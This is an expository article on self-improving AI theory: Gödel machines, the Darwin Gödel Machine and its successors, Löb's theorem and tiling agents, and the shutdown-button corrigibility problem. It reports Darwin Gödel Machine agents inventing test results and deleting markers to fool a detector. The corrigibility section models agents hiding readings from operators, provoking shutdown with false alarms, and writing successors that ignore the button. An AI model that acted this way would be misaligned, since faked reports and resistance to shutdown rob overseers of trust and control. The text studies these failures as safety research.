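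Schmidhuber accepts the limit but disputes its importance. He argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. But people often adopt changes without proof, after trying them out, so this defence works only against a rival who also insists on proof. His stronger argument concerns Rice's theorem, which makes every nontrivial question about what programs compute *undecidable*, meaning that no program that always halts answers it correctly in every case. He notes that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine meets a limited number of events in a limited life. The plant example depends on the same idealisation, because it needs a plant that runs for ever. For a machine with a finite life, the main obstacle is the time needed to find a proof.

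### Proofs that take too long

The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof techniques, giving more to those with a higher prior probability. In phase *i*, it runs every technique *w* whose probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ for 2ⁱP(w) steps, then undoes the effects. Schmidhuber proves that if a technique *w* can find the proof in *f* steps, the searcher takes at most a constant multiple of *f*/P(w) steps. Because P(w) does not depend on how hard the problem is, he calls this the optimal order of complexity.

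The constant can be enormous. If a programming language has 64 equally likely instructions, a technique 20 instructions long has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁶, so the searcher has to run for roughly 10³⁶ steps before it executes the first step of that technique. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would take about 40 billion years, or three times the age of the universe. Schmidhuber criticised Marcus Hutter's earlier designs for huge hidden constants of this kind. His own machine has the advantage that it can rewrite its slow searcher, but it must first use that searcher to find a proof.

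Schmidhuber gives several reasons to hope that the machine can find the proofs it needs. It only has to prove which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of a subroutine saves more time than installing the change takes. The proof searcher can reuse techniques that worked before. Designers can add useful theorems to the axioms to spare the machine from deriving them, although Schmidhuber leaves open which ones. He also points out that important mathematical proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, already depend on computers. These examples establish that some rewrites have short proofs, but not that these include the rewrites that make a complex AI system more capable.

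The opposite claim, that useful proofs are out of reach in practice, has also been argued for but not proved. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, support it with an example. Even a change that seems beneficial, such as giving a programming agent built on a language model an extra tool for running tests, may help in one set-up and confuse the agent in another, depending on how its developers trained the model. Nobody has axioms from which to derive whether such a change will help, so Zhang and colleagues try it and measure the result.

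### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine belongs to a line of work that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces back to Gödel Agent, a language-model system that modifies its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model that stays fixed and a Python program that can change. The program gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

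Zhang and colleagues keep an archive of agents, and each of the 80 rounds adds one attempt at a new one:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores and fewer working offspring have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its program.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents on the SWE-bench benchmark go on to 200.
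4. The new agent enters the archive if its program runs and can still edit code.

The last condition does not require improvement, so an agent that scores worse than its parent can enter the archive and have offspring. The design allows this because a poor version may lead to a good one. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine could accept such a temporary loss only with a proof that it would lead to a larger gain later.

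On SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real Python software, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so the lower final score on the full benchmark suggests that part of the gain on the 50 tasks came from choosing the agent that happened to do best on them.

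The rest of the gain carried over to a different benchmark and a newer language model. The agent that the search had found on SWE-bench scored 28.9% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on Polyglot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newer model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The full system also did better than two control versions, one in which the original agent made all the modifications and one with no archive, in which each version replaced the last.

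### A perfect score without the work

Zhang and colleagues also report that their agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had never run, and invented the results. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this, scoring each agent with a detector that relied on markers the program left in its records whenever it used a tool. After two modifications, one agent got a perfect score of 2.0 while still inventing results. It had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector found nothing wrong. Another agent, which had reduced the problem by legitimate means, scored only 1.67.

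Requiring a proof would not have prevented this. If the utility axioms had equated success with the detector's output, a Gödel machine could have proved that removing the markers would raise its utility. Proof protects a designer from predicting the score wrongly, but not from scoring the wrong thing. Testing is open to both errors, and repetition can make them worse. Moser and colleagues constructed a chain of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls.

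Hiding the test helps to some extent. Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they did not. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a later system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement by reliability, from formal verifiers at the top to a system's self-assessment at the bottom. They observe that the strength of demonstrated improvements follows the same order.

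### What the successors guarantee

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes with no theorem. It also relies on the assumption that an agent which scores higher on programming tasks will be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) report in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this assumption often fails. They judge an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 60 of 240, for a pooled rate of 30%. Agent B solves only 24 of 60, but its descendants solve 144 of 240, for a pooled rate of 56%. Selection by clade favours B, even though A has the higher individual score.

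This measure restores a link to the original theorem. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the result, access to the measure's true value is enough to simulate a Gödel machine, under certain assumptions. The true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the working system must estimate it from those tested so far. The system therefore only approximates the ideal that the theorem describes, and the theorem does not guarantee that any particular rewrite is an improvement.

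In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure written by people turns test records into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite this procedure too. Their system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and it also improved at tasks outside programming. Its score at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 71%, partly because it learned to give answers in the required format, which the first agent had failed to do. The improved procedure also helped in a new field, grading mathematical proofs. All the evidence comes from tests, and the researchers state that it does not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

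A further design, described in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), changes the evaluators as well. It divides the search into periods. During each period, a fixed AI reviewer grades the agents' work. At the end of the period, another reviewer may replace the current one if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system then discards all the scores that depended on the old reviewer. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the resulting agent passed 82.1% of the tasks held back from the search, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed evaluators.

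Iacob and colleagues prove two limited guarantees. The standard stays fixed within a period, so the analysis behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine applies if its other assumptions hold. When a new reviewer replaces an old one, its true score on the fixed examples is at most 2η below the old one's, where η is the largest error in estimating any reviewer's score. If the estimates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, a reviewer that is right 80% of the time could at worst be replaced by one that is right 74% of the time. The bound covers only the kind of judgment that the examples measure, and the reviewer's accuracy could fall further if the agents produce work unlike the examples.

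*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) returns to proof. It presents a self-improvement program for language models and a proof that the program is equivalent to Schmidhuber's machine and inherits its global optimality theorem. An equivalent program also inherits the theorem's conditions, so its designers would still have to supply true axioms about the language model and the world in which it acts.

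## Successors that must trust each other's proofs

Before a Gödel machine replaces its proof searcher, it may have to prove that it can trust proofs its successor has not yet found. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, studied this step in a simpler design and found that a theorem of logic is an obstacle to it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their draft, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named them *tiling agents* because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

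### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent runs the water plant, and its goal is to never let the tank overflow. It reasons in a formal system T, whose axioms describe the plant and include ordinary arithmetic. Safe(b) stands for the statement "action b does not make the tank overflow". The agent's one rule is to take an action b only after finding a proof of Safe(b) in T.

Building a successor is also an action. Suppose the agent, now a parent, has designed a faster program that uses the same system T and the same rule. Before starting this program, the parent needs a proof that the program will never make the tank overflow.

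The parent cannot check each of its successor's actions in advance by simulating it, because the successor will meet situations the parent has not foreseen and find actions the parent would not have thought of. If the parent could work all of these out itself, it would have little use for a successor. A weak chess player can have good reason to expect a strong program to win without being able to predict its next move.

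Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the parent to approve its successor without predicting particular actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and the reasoning it requires is called *Vingean reflection*. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), the parent has to reason more abstractly about the successor's properties. For example, it may inspect the successor's code and establish that the pump starts only when the program has a valid proof.

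The parent's argument would then have three lines:

1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves Safe(b).
2. If T proves Safe(b), then Safe(b) is true.
3. Therefore every action that the successor takes is safe.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 has to hold for every action b, since the parent does not know which ones the successor will take. A person who believes T's axioms will accept line 2 at once, but the parent has to prove it in T.

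### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system T with enough arithmetic can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that T already proves. In symbols, where □φ means "T proves φ", if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ. T can then reason as follows:

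1. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the equivalence.
2. □L → □(□L → φ). T can prove that it proves line 1, so a proof of L would give it a proof of □L → φ.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ). If T proves "if A then B" and also proves A, it proves B.
4. □L → □□L. If T proves a statement, it can check the proof and so prove that the proof exists.
5. □L → □φ. This follows from lines 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ. This is the assumption of the theorem.
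7. □L → φ. This follows from lines 5 and 6.
8. L. Line 7 is the statement to which L is equivalent.
9. □L. T has just proved L, so it can prove that it did.
10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

Let b be the action "open the inlet fully and leave it open", which floods the plant. For line 2 of the parent's argument, T has to prove "if T proves that opening the inlet is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that opening the inlet is safe. But T's axioms describe the plant correctly and imply that this action floods it, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, the parent cannot prove line 2 for this action, and therefore cannot prove the general statement that line 2 holds for every action.

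To be sure that the successor will not open the inlet, the parent must show that T cannot prove the false statement that opening it is safe. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including this one, so the parent would have to prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

LessWrong defines the *Löbian obstacle* as the inability to form this kind of trust. The obstacle stops the parent from approving even an exact copy of itself on these grounds. The parent could approve a successor restricted to actions that the parent had itself proved safe, but that successor would violate the Vingean principle. Unlike the failures with the flooded plant and the forged reward, this one does no damage, but the agent fails the requirement that a self-improving agent should be able to approve a good successor.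 The practical danger is that designers whose agent approves nothing may loosen the rule in a way that lets bad successors through.

### A program that is asked about chocolate

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the design to a puzzle with two questions. Someone asks a program X either "Would you like some chocolate?" or "Here is the source code of another program Y. Do you accept it as your successor?" X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. X can consult an oracle that reports whether a statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, so the puzzle can ignore the time needed to find proofs.

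All the programs below say yes to chocolate. They differ in the successors that they accept.

| X accepts Y if | X accepts itself | X accepts losers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | No |
| Y has the same source code as X | Yes | No |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | No | No |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" | Yes | Yes |
| PA proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | No |
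| PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts | Yes | No |

A program that accepts only exact copies of itself wins, but it rejects a successor whose code differs by one space. A program X that accepts every program PA proves to be a winner is less rigid, but it runs into the Löbian obstacle. If X is a winner, it does not accept a program N that says no to chocolate, so PA does not prove that N is a winner. PA must then be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. PA can carry out this argument itself, so a proof in PA that X is a winner would yield a proof in PA that PA is consistent, and no such proof exists. X therefore rejects itself even though it is a winner.

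To repair the earlier rule, which rejects too much, X can instead accept Y when PA proves the conditional "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X then accepts itself, because the conditional is trivially true when Y is X, but it also accepts everything else. By the definition of a winner, if X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y is a winner. So if PA proves that X accepts Y, it also proves the conditional, which makes X accept Y. PA can therefore prove "if PA proves that X accepts Y, then X accepts Y". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that X accepts Y. This argument doesn't depend on what Y does, so X accepts even N.

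Counting steps avoids both problems. A program loses in one step if it says no to chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that says no, and so on. X now accepts Y if PA proves, for every n, that if X cannot lose in n steps, neither can Y. X says yes to chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. If PA proves only true statements, no Y that X accepts can lose in one step either. X therefore cannot lose in two steps, and neither can Y. The same argument extends to every number of steps, so X is a winner. X also accepts itself and every program that PA proves to be a winner.

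This rule works because X never has to prove that it is a winner. People outside the program conclude this from their own belief that PA is sound. But the rule rejects a successor that applies the same test with proofs in a stronger system, such as ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. Accepting that successor would require a proof in PA that ZF will not "prove" false claims about programs that refuse chocolate, and PA cannot prove this. The last rule in the table, proposed by a reader called Wei, is even stricter about successors that accept more than their parents. The puzzle's author found a program that the step-counting rule accepts and Wei's rule does not.

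*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) takes up the same puzzle and reports that basic tiling seems to work if a program proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Payor notes that the idea is not new. If worded carelessly, it fails in the same way as the conditional rule. Suppose an agent calls an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. Then "if T proves that the action is acceptable, it is acceptable" is true by definition and T can prove it, so by Löb's theorem every action is acceptable, including flooding the plant.

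### Trust that runs out

The parent could also give its successor a weaker formal system. Let T₁ be T with added axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the axioms added to T₁ cover only proofs in T, not proofs in T₁ itself. A parent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃. The fifth successor reasons in T and cannot approve a successor of its own.

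Starting with a stronger system delays the end of the sequence but doesn't prevent it. A parent that uses the union of all the systems T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on can trust a successor that uses any one of them. But it has to pick one, perhaps number one million, and the number then goes down with each successor. Logicians can continue the series beyond this union with infinite ordinal numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals is also finite.

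Each generation also loses mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player eventually wins whatever the order of the cuts. PA can prove this for a hydra of any given height, but not for all heights. The stronger system, PA with added axioms that whatever PA proves is true, can prove it for all heights. A successor with the weaker system therefore cannot solve some problems that its parent could, which defeats the purpose of self-improvement.

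An endless chain pointing the other way would avoid this loss, but its systems are inconsistent if they all have the same form. Suppose each of the systems S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on includes the axiom that the next one's proofs are true, and none includes this axiom about itself. A parent using S₀ builds a successor using S₁, and the chain never runs out. Because the systems have the same form, S₀ proves that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in S₁ when every index goes up by one. S₀ therefore proves that its own proofs are true, and by Löb's theorem it proves everything.

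Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this step with a condition. In their version, Sₙ may rely on the proofs of Sₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. The systems can check this for any particular n, so each can approve its successor. But they cannot prove it for all n at once, so S₀ cannot shift its proofs upward in general. The resulting systems are consistent, and none is weaker than T. However, S₀ also proves that some number does encode a contradiction in ZF, because it can prove that it would otherwise be inconsistent. This theorem is false if ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe.

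### The procrastination paradox

In 2013, Yudkowsky described what can go wrong when this kind of trust continues forever. Suppose the pump in the water plant has a worn seal. The goal is for some agent to replace it, on any day. A new agent takes over every morning, and the agent on day n reasons in Sₙ. Each agent replaces the seal unless it can prove that a later agent will.

On day 0, the agent reasons that the day 1 agent will either replace the seal or have a proof that a later agent will. Because it trusts that whatever the day 1 agent proves is true, it concludes that a later agent will replace the seal, so it leaves the seal alone. Every later agent reasons the same way about its successor, so none ever replaces the seal, even though each has a valid proof that a later agent will.

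This can happen even though the chain is consistent. No agent derives a contradiction, because no single day without action refutes the claim that somebody will act later. But all the agents prove that claim, and it is false, so their systems are consistent but unsound. The false belief about ZF has the same form. In both cases the system proves that a certain number exists, either the number of a day on which somebody acts or the code of a contradiction, when no such number exists.

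Agents that use ever weaker systems do not have this problem. An agent using plain T cannot approve a successor, so it cannot prove that one will replace the seal and has to do the job itself. Its predecessors can delay for at most as many days as there are systems above T. The same limit on trust makes these systems useless for long chains of successors.

The paradox affects goals that an agent must reach at some time, but mostly doesn't affect requirements about what the agent must never do. A program that violates "never say no to chocolate" does so at some definite step, which is why the step-counting rule could cover every case. But a rule that only forbids bad steps would let the agent put off fixing the worn seal forever.

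### A number that the agent does not know

A repair that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call *parametric polymorphism* keeps the limit but hides its size from the agent. They add a constant k to the system and give the agent no information about it except that it is a whole number, zero or greater. They then add this axiom for every statement φ:

If k > 0 and the system proves φ, then φ is true with k − 1 in place of k.

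In the plant, the parent's requirement becomes "the tank does not overflow in the next k steps". A successor with the same system acts only when it has proved this statement. If k is above zero, the axiom lets the parent conclude that the successor's action is safe for k − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one step, so the whole plan is safe for k steps, which is what the parent has to prove. If k is zero, there are no steps to prove safe. Because parent and successor use the same system, the mathematics does not get weaker from one generation to the next.

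To show that the system is consistent, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff interpret k as an actual number. With k = 0 the new axiom is trivially true, so the ordinary whole numbers satisfy the system. If they satisfy it with k = n, everything the system proves is true with k = n, which is what the axiom requires when k = n + 1. By induction, they satisfy the system for every value of k. People outside the system can therefore conclude that the tank is safe for any number of steps they choose.

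The number k also limits procrastination. If the goal is to replace the seal within k days, each day of delay uses one up, and the agent cannot prove that any are left.

The drawback of parametric polymorphism is that nobody can say what k stands for. The system's designer knows that k is a device for getting around Löb's theorem, but an agent reasoning in the system has to treat it as a fact about the world, and it is unclear what believing such a fact would involve. The technique shows that an agent can approve equally strong successors without contradiction, but it does not describe a reasonable way for an agent to think.

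### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, but an agent might instead rely on a high probability that its successor is trustworthy. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. He did not show that any agent reasoning this way would approve successors like itself.

Self-reference also causes problems for agents that reason with probabilities. An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign any probability to the sentence "The probability that I assign to this sentence is below one half". If it assigns a probability below one half, it can see that the sentence is true and should assign 1. If it assigns one half or more, it can see that the sentence is false and should assign 0.

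Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proposed *probabilistic reflection*, which lets the agent know its own probabilities to any precision short of exact. The agent can then give the sentence a probability of exactly one half but be certain only that this probability lies between, say, 0.499 and 0.501. It cannot tell whether the probability is above or below one half, so it has no reason to change it. This avoids contradiction, but Demski and colleagues note that no computer could feasibly carry it out. The 2013 draft on tiling agents contained no design for an agent that would use it.

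*Logical induction*, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, can in principle run on a computer. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet had time to settle. For example, before computing a remote digit of π, a logical inductor may give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10%. It treats a probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. Under the standard theory of probability, no bookmaker should be able to find a set of bets on which the agent is certain to lose. This requirement is too strict here, because a bookmaker who had computed the digit could always win. A logical inductor only has to resist bookmakers whose strategies are easy to describe and compute.

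Over time, a logical inductor corrects any error that such a strategy could exploit, including errors about its own future prices. This gives it a form of self-trust, but the guarantees apply only in the long run. Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that has to decide today whether to start its successor gets no assurance from beliefs that only become reliable eventually. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* lists conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would approve successors like itself, and claims that a logical inductor meets some of them in the limit. The post warns that the proof may have serious problems and invites readers to look for flaws in it.

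### Demski's tiling theorems

Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, has done most of the recent work on tiling. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) he wrote that he knew of nobody else from the earlier research still working on it. He supervised four people on the subject in the spring of 2025. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, are his co-authors on *Understanding Trust*.

Their agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned what situation it was in. This choice avoids cases in which an ordinary agent would want to change itself. For example, suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he gives the agent $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent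 that pays is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, paying is a pure loss, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, this agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays, replacing its way of making decisions. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no reason for this rewrite.

Demski and colleagues prove a simple theorem for a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) that chooses its entire policy in one calculation. For every policy that includes self-modification, some policy without it produces the same outward behaviour, so self-modification can never be strictly better if utility depends only on that behaviour. They find the result unsatisfying because all decisions come from a single calculation, so no earlier agent has to trust a later one. The result also does not account for the Vingean principle, since a powerful agent could not work out its response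 to every possible situation in advance.

The original version of UDT chooses each action separately, while uncertain about its other choices. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability p, pressing green has an expected value of 10p dollars and pressing red 5(1 − p). It therefore presses red whenever p is below one third, although two green presses would be best. Such an agent would gain by rewriting its own decision rule, so any tiling theorem for it has to assume that such problems do not arise.

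The main theorem of Demski and colleagues gives conditions under which this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The agent satisfies the Vingean principle in one important respect, because it knows that its later action will come from its own decision rule but does not know which action that will be. It therefore concludes that it would gain nothing by forcing a particular action on its later self.

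The conditions are demanding. Each self-modification changes the agent's response to a single observation, is certain to work, and cannot trigger further modifications. The agent must also value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they concede that this requirement almost violates the Vingean principle. They describe their results as mathematical sketches. The conclusion also allows ties, so the agent might still accept a change it rates as equally good.

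Demski has since removed one of the restrictions in a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. It treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, rather than treating self-modifications as a special class with known and certain effects, so it also covers accidents like the Mars rover's. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (January 2026), he calls the paper an incremental improvement. In *Coherent Care* (February 2026), he was still gathering ideas for his next theorem and had found it difficult to settle on an achievable step.

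*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about the value of later choices. It allows the agent to misjudge this value by an amount ε and finds that self-modification can then look better than the best alternative by at most ε, so the error does not grow in the proof. The paper also argues that a learning agent's average error tends to zero under further conditions, for example that the agent keeps exploring its environment. Even if this is right, the agent could still make large errors at increasingly rare moments. If it makes a bad, permanent change at such a moment, it may have no chance to learn from it. Demski and colleagues themselves raise the related difficulty that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent modification is, because it never observes all the consequences.

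### Whether real systems face the obstacle

Language models and the agents built on them do not search for a proof before they act. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, accepts new versions of itself based on test results. Löb's theorem does not prevent a system from accepting a successor on such evidence, so it gives no reason to expect these systems to get stuck. The obstacle would affect them if they or their designers required the kind of certainty that only proof provides.

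Defenders of the research have argued that a long series of self-modifications does need something close to that certainty. Their example is a computer emulation of a human brain that edits itself a billion times. If it relied on ordinary human judgment for each edit, it would probably either end up with different values or stop because it could not reach the confidence each step requires. They know of no method other than formal proof that would provide that confidence. This argument rests on the lack of an alternative, so it weakens if probabilistic methods improve.

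In the discussion below *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and require solutions that look less suspicious. He considers it a mistake to demand a proof of safety for every action, and would rather prove properties of the system as a whole. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents. He concedes that tiling results are far from giving engineers advice that isn't already obvious.

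Demski now aims to find out when people can justifiably trust an AI. His project in the mentoring programme MATS, described on its page *Abram Demski*, models human scientific progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to work out when the first should trust the second. People are then in the position of the parent AI, since they have to approve a system whose particular actions they cannot predict, so avoiding formal proof does not remove the Vingean problem.

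A different response is to keep part of the system fixed. Suppose the water plant has a gate that never changes and that installs a new control program only with a proof in T that the program is safe for as long as it is in charge. The control programs cannot approve anything themselves, so none of them has to trust another's proofs. People who believe that T is sound can conclude that every installed program is safe, no matter how many came before it.

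The fixed gate avoids the obstacle, but it allows only the control programs to improve. They may get better without end, while the formal system and the standard of proof stay the same. The approach also depends on having a requirement that concerns one program at a time, such as "The tank does not overflow while this program is in charge." If the gate had to prove that installing a program is best for the whole future, as a Gödel machine does, the proof would have to cover later programs that the gate has not yet checked. The gate would then need to prove that its own future approvals are correct, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

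A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* proposed a looser version for machine learning, in which the learning algorithm stays fixed while the system it trains becomes very powerful. He thought that current deep learning works this way and that such systems might be easier to reason about. Demski answered that if nobody knows what algorithm a trained system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement. He also doesn't think it is enough to study what the training would converge to, because any interesting learning system takes too long to converge. The assumption that the learning algorithm stays fixed is even weaker when AI systems also write the code that trains their successors.

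## The shutdown button and the utility function meant to respect it

Tiling agents pass their goals on to their successors, which is useful only if the goals are right. If the designers have made a mistake, they need to stop or change the agent, but an agent that wants to preserve its goals has a reason to resist them. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether a utility function could remove that reason. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They studied the simplest such intervention, a button that shuts the agent down, and published a utility function meant to make the agent respect the button, along with proofs that this design fails.

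### Five requirements

The programmers start with two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes. U_S rewards shutting down. The programmers want to combine them into one function U, so that an agent maximising U meets five requirements:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- No prevention: it has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
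- No provocation: it has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- Successors: it has an incentive to build other agents only if they obey the button too.
- Normal work: in all other respects it maximises U_N.

In the model, the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. The simplest combined utility function scores the outcome by U_N if the button was not pressed and by U_S if it was.

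Suppose the agent in the water plant expects 10 points from normal work, and there is a 50% chance that the operators will press the button. It can give up one point to hide bad readings from them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or to set off false alarms, which raises it to 90%. The table shows the expected utility of each action for three possible values of shutting down.

| Action | Chance of a press | Points from normal work | Total if shutdown is worth 4 | Total if shutdown is worth 10 | Total if shutdown is worth 20 |
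|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 50% | 10 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Hide readings | 10% | 9 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Set off alarms | 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The agent hides the readings if shutdown is worth 4 points, sets off the alarms if it is worth 20, and does neither if it is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation cost nothing, only a value of exactly 10 would remove the incentive to manipulate. Soares and colleagues prove that for any costly action that makes a press less likely, a low enough value of shutdown makes the action worthwhile, and that a high enough value does the same for any costly action that makes a press more likely.

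The programmers cannot keep the value fixed at 10, because the amount the agent can earn from normal work changes. If the plant gains a new reservoir and normal work becomes worth 15 points, shutdown at 10 points is a loss, and the agent hides the readings again.

### The compensating term

*Utility indifference*, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the value of shutdown to the agent's prospects. If there is no press, the agent gets U_N as before. If there is a press, it gets U_S + f(a), where *a* is its first action and

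f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

If someone presses the button, the agent receives f in addition to its shutdown utility, where f is the normal utility it would have expected without a press minus the utility it expects from shutting down. Suppose shutdown is worth 4 points. If the agent carries on, f is 10 − 4 = 6, so a press is worth 4 + 6 = 10 points, the same as no press. If it hides the readings, f is 9 − 4 = 5, so it gets 9 points either way. The same is true of the false alarms. The chance of a press no longer affects the total, so the agent will not give up any normal utility to change that chance. Once someone has pressed the button, f is a constant, so the agent chooses its final action by U_S and shuts down.

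The formula therefore meets the obedience requirement and, read literally, the normal-work requirement. It also removes the reason to spend resources on manipulation. But LessWrong's *utility indifference* calls an earlier version flawed because it subtracts a utility function, citing the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The version above also subtracts U_S.

### Successors that ignore the button

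According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, one aim of the technique is for the AI to want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues prove that their formula does not achieve this.

Suppose the plant's agent has to write a program for a second pump. A program that obeys the button takes a little longer to write, so normal work is worth 9.9 points with it and 10 with a program that ignores the button. U_S gives −1,000 points if the second pump keeps running after a press. With the obedient program, the agent expects 9.9 points whether or not anyone presses the button. With the disobedient program, the compensation f is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so a press is worth −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 points. The agent therefore expects 10 points with or without a press, and it writes the disobedient program. A larger penalty in U_S would not change this choice, because f would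 grow by the same amount.

The same thing happens whenever the agent adds hardware, starts new processes or rewrites its own code. Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser until the button is pressed cannot use any resources to make its successors obey. If it should use some, the programmers have to decide how much. Letting it do whatever it takes is a bad answer, because it could then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

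### Planning as though nobody will press

Before the button is pressed, the agent maximises its expected normal utility *given that there is no press*, so it plans like an ordinary agent that is certain the button will not be pressed. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a result by Armstrong that indifference is equivalent, in a certain sense, to this kind of ignorance about the button.

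Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show how this goes wrong. Heads gives the agent 10 points of normal utility and tails gives it nothing. If the agent only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore expects 10 points if it builds the arm, so it builds it, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

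This violates the no-provocation requirement. If a device already existed that pressed the button after heads, the agent would dismantle it, which violates the no-prevention requirement. The example is harmless, but an agent that cannot reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointing outcome so that people press the button.

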